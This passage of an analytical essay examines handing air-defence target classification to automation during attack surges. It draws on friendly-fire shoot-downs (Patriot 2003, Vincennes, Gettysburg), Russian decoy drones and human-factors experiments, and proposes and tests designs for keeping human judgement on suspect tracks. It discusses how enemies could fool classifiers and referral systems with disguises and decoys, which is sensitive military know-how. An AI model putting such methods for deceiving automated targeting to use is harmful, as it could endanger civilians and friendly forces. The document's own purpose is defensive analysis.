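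The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed requirements on 10 June in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could eventually show how often automatic classification goes wrong during attacks. This was only a committee draft, and the administration had proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the weapons.

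DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego warned that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians, because the host country could then restrict US access to its bases. The letter gives no example of such an attack, but it adds a motive for deception, since an enemy may gain as much from making a defence shoot at the wrong aircraft as from getting past it.

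The Pentagon has meanwhile put pressure on officials who delay or deny requests to use counter-drone capabilities. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a memorandum of 5 November tells them to record any such delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The memorandum responds to drones flying over US bases and is separate from the revision of Directive 3000.09. Faster permission to use a weapon does not by itself change who judges its targets.

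### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, interrogated the track electronically, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

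The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the Tornado's misclassification as an anti-radiation missile to very broad criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought they should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

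The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on threats specific to Iraq or on false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked much of the wider air picture. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed its path.

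The human approval of this engagement added little because almost everything the crew knew about the track came from the software or from an identification check that gave no answer. An officer with more time but the same information might have made the same mistake.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the firing in *Army of None* (2018). A commander ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the crew needed them. The system was in an automatic firing mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the people involved handed the firing decision to the system without meaning to.

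A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it.

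With so many friendly flights, even a low error rate matters. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at everything labelled a missile would be wrong in almost a third of its engagements. In a heavy attack with 200 real missiles and the same number of sorties, that crew would be wrong in only 2 percent of them.

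The Patriot cases are good evidence that a crew's trust in automatic classification can be fatal, and that a person who approves each shot may not correct a classification error. They are only indirect evidence that a machine is easier to deceive than a person, because nobody was trying to deceive Patriot. They also happened when there were few enemy missiles, although the system was in a preset mode meant for a surge. A reliable workload trigger might therefore have left more of the work with people, but they might still have misidentified the aircraft because they lacked relevant information.

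### USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. The airliner was climbing throughout, within its assigned air corridor, and transmitting a civil identity code, but several crew members reported that it was descending and gaining speed. The Aegis system had measured its altitude correctly, but the large displays did not show it, so operators had to read it from smaller screens.

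Early on, one operator mistakenly reported that the airliner had a military identity code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the interrogation equipment set to the range of the airport as the airliner flew away. After that report, other operators seem to have interpreted new data to fit the attack they expected. Fogarty's report called this "scenario fulfillment" and listed stress and fixation on the task as likely contributors.

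The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. He was also directing the surface battle, and the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. He had reason to fear waiting, since Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark* the year before, after its crew failed to defend it in time. But David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

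Fogarty's report concluded that the captain of the *Vincennes* might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. This is the incident's strongest evidence against assuming that a person under pressure will correct a machine, because the system's measurements were right and people introduced the error. The detection rate of 0.4 for an overloaded officer in the earlier invented example rests on the assumption that the officer would still add some useful judgement, but for several minutes the *Vincennes* crew's judgement made their picture of the situation less accurate.

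However, knowing an aircraft's altitude does not identify it. The recordings do not show that the 1988 software, in full control, would have recognised an airliner and held fire. An automatic rule based on the false military code and the unanswered warnings might also have led to a launch. The case supports giving people better displays and checking their reports against the recorded data at least as much as it supports giving the machine authority.

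Neither the *Vincennes* nor the Patriot units had a trigger that changed the division of tasks when workload rose, and no enemy disguised anything in these incidents. In all three shoot-downs, a harmless aircraft was mistaken for an attacker, whereas the disguise discussed in the previous section makes an attacker look harmless. Requiring more evidence before firing would make another Flight 655 less likely but might also give a disguised attacker more time. The three shoot-downs were chosen because they went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often crews or software identify aircraft correctly.

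### Friendly aircraft in recent barrages

A more recent shoot-down happened under conditions closer to a surge. On 22 December 2024, during a night of Houthi drone and missile attacks in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that its crew had mistaken for anti-ship missiles. One of the ship's missiles destroyed an aircraft, whose two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

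US Navy investigators concluded in a report published in December 2025 that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available at the time. He had lost awareness of the situation around the ship, and the team in the command centre could not help him regain it. The investigators also found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group, which they blamed in part for the error.

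On the *Gettysburg*, as on the *Vincennes*, a human decision-maker failed to correct a misidentification under attack. Overload may not have caused the failure, since investigators also found training and teamwork problems that predated the attack. But the case weakens the claim that modern displays have solved the problem seen on the *Vincennes* in 1988. If the captain had already lost awareness, leaving every decision to him would have done little to protect the aircraft.

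On 2 March 2026, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. In this initial statement, which was not the result of an inquiry, Central Command did not explain who or what had identified the fighters as hostile, so the incident cannot be counted as a failure of automation or of human judgement. The incident shows that many friendly aircraft can be flying among hostile ones during a barrage, which makes firing at everything unacceptable.

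### Decoys in mixed salvos

Russia's attacks on Ukraine are the clearest evidence that enemies deliberately add false targets to surges. Russian forces launch armed Shahed-type drones alongside cheap decoys, such as the foam and plywood Gerbera, and often missiles. Some decoys carry a lens that reflects radar strongly, which makes them look like larger aircraft. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones then aimed at Ukraine, citing people with knowledge of Russian production and drone warfare.

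The attacks are also large. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones per missile. On the night of 6 to 7 September 2025, Ukraine's air force reported 810 drones and decoys along with 13 missiles.

If half of the objects in such an attack are decoys, deception is far more common than the 4 percent in the earlier invented surge. This supports the premise that deceptive inputs are concentrated in surges, at least when the enemy creates the surge. But it does not mean that a person should examine each object. If a decoy and a Shahed look alike on radar, an officer can outperform the software only with other information, such as a camera image or a report from someone who heard the engine.

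A defender also does not always need to tell Shaheds from decoys. Suppose a Shahed that gets through causes damage worth 100 units on average, a decoy causes none, and half of the objects are decoys. An unidentified object that gets through then causes 50 units of damage on average. An interceptor that costs 5 units is worth firing if it is likely to hit, but a missile that costs 200 units is not, even if the object is a Shahed. In this case, the choice of interceptor matters more than further study of the track.

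Human judgement is more valuable when some mistakes have worse consequences than others. A crew that mistakes a decoy for a Shahed wastes an interceptor, but one that mistakes a missile for a decoy may lose a power station, and one that mistakes a friendly fighter for a missile may kill its pilots. If the machine takes over the many slow drones, people can spend their time on the few objects that might be something else. This helps the defence only if an enemy cannot easily make a more dangerous weapon look like a slow drone.

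### When approval takes longer than the time available

Ukrainian operators come under pressure when drones arrive together in one place, so high national totals do not by themselves show that operators are overloaded. One officer who had to approve an engagement against each of 810 drones over ten hours would have 44 seconds for each. If 50 crews shared the drones equally, each crew would face one about every 37 minutes.

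Suppose 40 drones approach a city within ten minutes, one officer has to approve every engagement, and a proper check takes 24 seconds. The officer needs 960 seconds of checking but has 600, enough for 25 drones. The other 15 get a decision without a proper check or no decision in time. If the officer approves them all, the log will show 40 human approvals, and nothing in it will distinguish the 25 real judgements from the rest. In general,

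largest share properly checked = time available ÷ (number of decisions × time per check)

A second officer would double the available time to 1,200 seconds, enough to check all 40 properly. Whether approval reflects a real check depends on staffing as well as pace.

Few air-defence crews could match the staffing that CSIS describes for Ukrainian and Russian strike missions. A typical mission with a small attack drone involves three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, an engineer, someone who watches the sensor feeds, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Human approval seems to be real on these missions because several people attend to one target.

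The same paper argues that software is "the only way out" of this demand for people, because human operators cannot handle the volume of data or the pace of decisions that uncrewed warfare will require. This is an opinion and a prediction, offered in support of wider use of autonomy. The paper gives no example of a Ukrainian crew that approved attacks without time to judge them. Its evidence does show why armies want one person to supervise more drones, which would leave less time for each approval. If a commander who now considers one attack for two minutes had to approve ten in the same time, each would get 12 seconds.

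In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Segye Ilbo. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or 21 people working an eight-hour shift each, which a large headquarters could provide. The report does not establish how many people reviewed the targets or for how long, so the number of targets alone does not prove that the review was superficial.

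### Drones that act when the link fails

Some drones already take over tasks from their operators during a mission, but in response to a lost radio link rather than high workload. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, which could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after the connection failed. It also describes Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their flight, prioritise targets and detonate without a radio signal.

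Under the definitions used here, this is adaptive automation with a critical-event trigger, because the drone takes over when the link fails. If jamming the radio is enough to cause that, an enemy can remove the operator without guessing a workload threshold or launching dozens of decoys. No person then sees the camera image, so a dummy aircraft on the runway has to fool only the drone.

The operator's earlier choice limits the damage because a drone that can attack only one selected aircraft has little room to choose wrongly. A drone allowed to attack any aircraft on the airfield depends much more on its own classifier. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits that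 rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits the weapon to targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

It is less clear how broadly an operator may describe such a group. The directive allows a particular formation of tanks but not a whole class of tank. Just Security gives the example of a swarm that arrives 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance found a formation, by which time the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they have to determine autonomously which ones belonged to the formation. An enemy who expected this could leave dummies where the tanks had been, and if the link were jammed, no operator could compare them with the original image.

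## Designs that keep human judgement on suspect inputs during a surge

The objection to automation that takes over when workload rises is strongest when the machine takes every track in a surge. A navy could keep the workload trigger but have the machine take only some of the tracks, leaving the officer to judge the ones most likely to be deceptive.

### Taking over routine work first

Under selective takeover, the machine takes only the inputs that look routine and leaves the rest to the officer. In the earlier invented case, a ship receives 200 inputs during surges, 8 of them deceptive. Suppose that having fewer inputs to judge lets the officer catch each deceptive one with probability 0.7, compared with 0.4 when overloaded and 0.8 when unhurried. If all eight stay with the officer, the officer catches an expected 8 × 0.7, or 5.6, of them. Adding the 1.6 expected detections from calm periods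 gives a total of 7.2 out of 10.

If half of the eight pass as routine, the officer catches 4 × 0.7 and the machine 4 × 0.2, and the total falls to 5.2.

| Who judges the surge inputs | Deceptive inputs that go to the machine | Total detections out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine judges all | 8 | 3.2 |
| Officer judges all | 0 | 4.8 |
| Machine takes routine inputs, half of the disguises pass | 4 | 5.2 |
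| Machine takes routine inputs, no disguise passes | 0 | 7.2 |

In general, if *q* is the share of deceptive surge inputs that pass as routine, the total is 7.2 − 4*q*. Selective takeover does worse than an overloaded officer once *q* exceeds 0.6, and no better than full takeover if every deceptive input passes. Its value therefore depends on the suspicion signal, the evidence the system uses to separate suspect inputs from routine ones.

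In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) tested a version of this on a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude and origin, then used a decision tree to label each object hostile or non-hostile. When followed correctly, the tree caught 87 percent of hostile objects and mislabelled 4.6 percent of the others. The machine used a simpler tree that caught 81 percent of hostile objects and mislabelled 18 percent of the others.

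The machine examined every object first and referred some to the person. It ranked them by a referral index:

referral index = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the person decides at that task load

Kaza and colleagues prove that, for a given number of referrals, referring the objects with the highest index minimises the expected cost. The software then compares different numbers of referrals, because each extra object makes the person less accurate on every object referred.

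Fourteen participants provided valid data in the main experiment. Each two-minute round had 30 objects. In half of the rounds the machine referred seven objects at random, and in the other half it used the index and rarely referred more than nine. The index led to significantly lower error costs. This is good evidence that software can choose what to refer better than chance, at least when nobody is trying to deceive it. However, the estimates of human accuracy may be too high, because they came from a separate experiment in which the researchers discarded 10 of 28 participants for completing too few tasks, and they may have coped worst with the load.

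The index also shows how a good disguise defeats selective takeover. In the experiment, the penalty was 12 units for missing a hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. If the machine rates an object 40 percent likely to be hostile, the expected penalty is 4.8 units if the machine handles it and about 0.8 if a person follows the tree correctly, so referral saves about 4 units. At 2 percent, the expected penalties are 0.24 for the machine and 0.39 for the person, so the machine keeps the object. An attacker disguised well enough to be rated 98 percent likely to be harmless is therefore not referred to the officer.

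### Reserving some judgements for people

Designers can prevent the system from automating certain decisions, however high the workload. O'Hara and Higgins accept that human judgement should be involved in some tasks because the consequences are so serious. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds. They want deeper human involvement when the risk is high, but would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. In a missile attack, the risk is high and time is short, and they do not say which should take priority. They also offer no experimental evidence that the checkpoints would work.

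The decision to clear a suspect track may be the most useful one to reserve for people when guarding against deception. The software could raise a track's label from neutral to suspect, but only a person could lower it again. An aircraft that approached fast from a hostile coast and then began transmitting a civil identity code would stay suspect until an officer had reviewed it.

This rule creates work for the officer, because harmless aircraft also behave oddly. If 60 of the 200 surge inputs looked suspect at some point and each took 12 seconds to clear, the officer would need 12 minutes. The rule also fails against an attacker that looks harmless from the moment the radar detects it, because that attacker has no suspect label to remove.

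### Combining load with signs of deception

A trigger based only on workload responds in the same way to 34 airliners and to 34 decoys. A combined trigger would also use evidence of deception:

| | Few signs of deception | Strong signs of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable load | Officer judges every track | Officer judges every track and gets an alert about suspect ones |
| Surge | Machine takes routine tracks | Suspect tracks go to the officer, and the machine takes other work |

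When a surge coincides with signs of deception, any suspect tracks the machine is handling go back to the officer despite the high load. To make room for them, the machine has to take over other tasks, such as handling the radio, controlling the helicopter or collecting flight data.

Signs of deception might include a radar return that does not match the camera image, an airliner missing from the flight schedule, or jamming of several sensors at once. Another might be an officer's rejection of the machine's label after reviewing it, which the Dutch naval design would count as a decline in performance. At least some of this evidence should come from outside the classifier that labels the tracks. Otherwise, a disguise that fools the classifier will also make the track seem less suspicious.

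An enemy can raise *q* by making attackers look more ordinary to the suspicion signal. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) shows a similar weakness in software that learns which cases to pass to another decision-maker. Two new kinds of attack significantly reduced existing systems' performance. A hardened version kept its performance high, but only against the attacks its designers tried.

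An enemy can also use decoys and jamming to make many harmless tracks look suspicious. Suppose this sends the officer so many tracks that the detection rate falls from 0.7 back to 0.4. Even if all eight deceptive inputs reach the officer, the total is 4.8, the same as with no takeover. If half of them also pass as routine, the total is 1.6 + 4 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2, or 4.0, which is worse than leaving everything to the overloaded officer.

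Designers could limit how many cases the officer receives. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tracks a person's cumulative workload and trains the software to keep the share of cases it refers between two limits. In one example, limits of 55 and 65 percent left the software with about 40 percent of the cases. But if 100 tracks look suspect and an officer can take only 50, the other 50 still need to be handled. A second officer could take them, or they could stay labelled "unknown", which would at least avoid wrongly showing them as "neutral".

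Repeated false warnings may also lead the officer to ignore the signal. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against people who make decisions with AI, argues that frequent attacks make users stop relying on the AI, which limits how much further attacks can influence them. Ignoring a suspicion signal instead helps the enemy, as intended, because an officer who has dismissed 40 false warnings may dismiss the one about a real attacker.

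### Limiting the machine to advice or a veto

Designers can also let the machine work on every track but restrict what it may do without the officer. During a surge, a system using the four naval levels might raise the machine's authority over routine tracks to VETO but leave it at ADVICE or CONSENT for suspect ones. At those two levels, a label changes only if the officer acts.

Some evidence suggests that people recover better from automation failures when the machine does less. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in a simulated air traffic control task were faster to resolve conflicts the automation had missed when they had been using a lower degree of automation.

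A veto protects against deception only if the officer notices the mistake in time. The paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes earlier research in which people monitoring automation were worse at detecting errors than people who did the task manually, even when the automation was unreliable.

Wrong advice can do harm even when the person makes every decision. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), 17 people in virtual reality watched the ground from a simulated drone and decided whether each object was a target. A marker around the object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The researchers warned participants that the AI was imperfect and gave them 2.5 seconds to answer.

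In dim light, participants were right only 43.5 percent of the time when the colour cue was wrong. Majority votes in simulated teams of eight, formed from the individual answers, did not help. They were right 42.6 percent of the time with wrong cues and 99 percent with correct ones. A vote corrects errors when people make different ones, but here the same colour had misled most of the team.

To reduce this effect, the system could prompt the officer for a judgement before showing its own assessment. Cowen and Williams similarly recommend "management by consent", in which operators approve decisions instead of stepping in only when something looks wrong, except when there is almost no time to respond. Both approaches take up time that the takeover was supposed to save.

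People may also reject good advice. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found strong aversion to algorithmic advice, especially when an attack could cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion. An officer who distrusts the automation and redoes its work gets little relief when it takes over tasks.

Baker and colleagues also tested a way to detect when advice has misled people. They recorded participants' EEG and trained software to use it to estimate whether each answer was correct. When they weighted the simulated votes by these estimates, accuracy with wrong cues rose from 42.6 to 68.3 percent. They suggest that a conflict between the EEG and the team's answer could prompt people to think again. Such a conflict could serve as another suspicion signal, but the researchers calculated the improvement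 afterwards from people who had worked alone. A ship under attack is also unlikely to have eight people free to look at each track.

### Sampling the tracks that the machine handles

With sampling, a person checks some of the tracks that the machine has labelled routine. The choice should be partly random so that an enemy cannot learn which tracks escape review.

Checking a sample of the machine's labels has a small direct benefit in a single surge. Suppose the machine takes 140 of the 200 inputs, including four deceptive ones, and catches an average of 0.8 of the four, leaving 3.2 mislabelled. A 10 percent sample would contain 14 tracks, of which an average of 0.32 would be mislabelled. An officer with a detection rate of 0.7 would catch an average of about 0.22 mislabelled tracks. This raises the total caught from 5.2 to 5.4 and takes 168 seconds at 12 seconds per track.

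Checking a sample of tracks helps more if finding one error leads to finding others. When a check exposes an attacker disguised as an airliner, the system could return every track in the same air lane to the officer. But a sample with no errors is only weak evidence that the machine is labelling tracks correctly. If it mislabels one track in 50, a sample of 14 will contain no errors about 75 percent of the time.

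People are also more likely to miss targets that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when 1 percent did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and has proved difficult to reduce. In the invented sample, about 2 percent of the tracks are mislabelled attackers, so a detection rate of 0.7 may be optimistic.

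Targets may be even rarer in real checks. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of cases containing a target well below 1 percent in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Many airports add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and find out when they miss one. A navy could plant disguised tracks during exercises and quiet watches. Doing this during an attack would be dangerous, because the crew might fire at a planted track or dismiss a real one as a test.

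### Making the takeover and handback visible

An officer can correct a takeover by the automation only if they notice it. In a 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues recommend clearly signalling when and why control is changing, and giving ample warning before the automation hands a task back. On the ship, each track could also show whether a person or the machine had last judged it. An officer about to fire would then see if no person had checked the "hostile" label.

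After their US Army study of handoffs, Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs by default and forced ones only in emergencies. But a surge during an attack is an emergency, so the crew would get a forced handoff, which preserved understanding less well in the study.

More signals can also make the overload worse. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, warn that signals can mask one another, and recommend spreading them across different senses. In an experiment on people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that touch cues raised participants' questionnaire ratings of awareness compared with visual cues alone, without increasing workload. Those ratings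 do not establish that participants understood more. A vibration might still alert an officer to a takeover without covering part of the screen, provided it does not also accompany every suspect track.

A rule that returns work to the officer when the track count falls could do so too soon. Hunt and Landowska (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, changed the size of a swarm between episodes and asked operators to rate their workload. After a small decrease, the ratings stayed high, although performance barely changed. Large changes weakened this effect. If the count falls from 34 tracks to 30, the officer may therefore still feel as busy as before.

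An enemy could send a second wave as the first one fades, while the officer is catching up on returned tracks. The system could return suspect tracks first, with a list of the labels it had changed, and keep the routine tracks until the officer had dealt with the suspect ones.

### How to test such a system

A test has to vary load and deception separately:

| | No deception | Deception |
|---|---|---|
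| Low load | How fast and accurate the crew normally is | Whether an unhurried officer can catch these disguises at all |
| High load | Whether a takeover helps in an honest surge | Whether a takeover raises or lowers detection |

Researchers would test all four combinations in three ways, with the officer keeping every task, the machine taking every task, and the machine taking over selectively. If selective takeover helped only in honest surges, it would reduce ordinary errors but would not answer the military objection.

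Researchers need to measure missed deceptions, false engagements, response times and recovery after handback. Missed deceptions are the deceptive inputs that neither the officer nor the machine identifies before a set deadline. False engagements must be counted too, because a crew could avoid missing any deception by treating every airliner as hostile. Response times should include the tracks nobody reached, or an officer who skipped all the hard ones would look fast. To measure recovery, researchers could time how long the officer takes to identify the returned tracks correctly and count how many of the machine's wrong labels remain.

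The test would need about 42 independent deceptive inputs under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 0.4 from one of 0.7 at the usual significance level. If 4 percent of inputs are deceptive, that means about 1,050 inputs under each rule. Making half of them deceptive would shorten the experiment, but participants would then expect deception and probably get better at detecting it. A separate team that knows the takeover rule should design the disguises and choose when the surge begins.

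No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done all this. Baker and colleagues come closest, combining low and high workload with correct and incorrect AI cues. But they raised workload by dimming the light rather than by adding objects to judge. They also report the effect of wrong cues only under high workload, so their results cannot show how much the workload contributed to the errors. The machine never took over or returned a task.

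Other recent experiments cover parts of the design. Kaza and colleagues varied the number of objects but included no deception, whereas Taylor's GPS experiment included it. Griffiths and colleagues studied what people did when automation failed, but an enemy did not cause the failures.

### When a human check costs more than it saves

All these designs assume that the officer has time to judge a suspect track. Suppose a ship detects a missile 40 kilometres away and needs 20 seconds to engage it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 133 seconds, which leaves 113 seconds for a decision. At 1,700 metres a second, about five times the speed of sound, it arrives in less than 24 seconds, which leaves less than four. In preliminary tests by Kaza and colleagues, people took between 9 and 15 seconds to classify one object with the decision tree. A mandatory check of that length would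 leave too little time to engage the faster missile.

Even a quick check can do more harm than good. When Baker and colleagues combined their participants into simulated pairs, the pairs were right 91.7 percent of the time with correct cues and 46.5 percent with wrong ones. Anyone who simply followed the cue would have been right every time it was correct. Human judgement therefore lost 8.3 percentage points of accuracy when the machine was right and gained 46.5 when it was wrong. It improved overall accuracy only if

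share of wrong cues × 0.465 > share of correct cues × 0.083

This is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than about 15 percent of the time. In the invented surge, 4 percent of inputs are deceptive and the machine misses 80 percent of those, so deception makes it wrong about 3 percent of the time. At that rate, checking every input this quickly would be worthwhile only if a missed deception did more than about five times as much harm as an ordinary error.

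The same calculation supports checking a smaller group of inputs that the machine often gets wrong. If the suspicion signal can pick out tracks that the machine mislabels 30 percent of the time, even these hurried judgements would improve accuracy. Otherwise, the officer's few seconds are probably better spent on other work.

The fastest threats are also harder to disguise. An attacker flying at 1,700 metres a second cannot pass as an airliner, although a decoy might still draw fire. A crew could authorise the machine in advance to engage anything above a certain speed on a course towards the ship, and require human approval for slower tracks. The criteria would need to be narrow to avoid repeating the Patriot battery's mistake with the British Tornado. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than 13 minutes to cover 40 kilometres, so the crew would have time to check a single drone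 but may not have time to check 40 at once.
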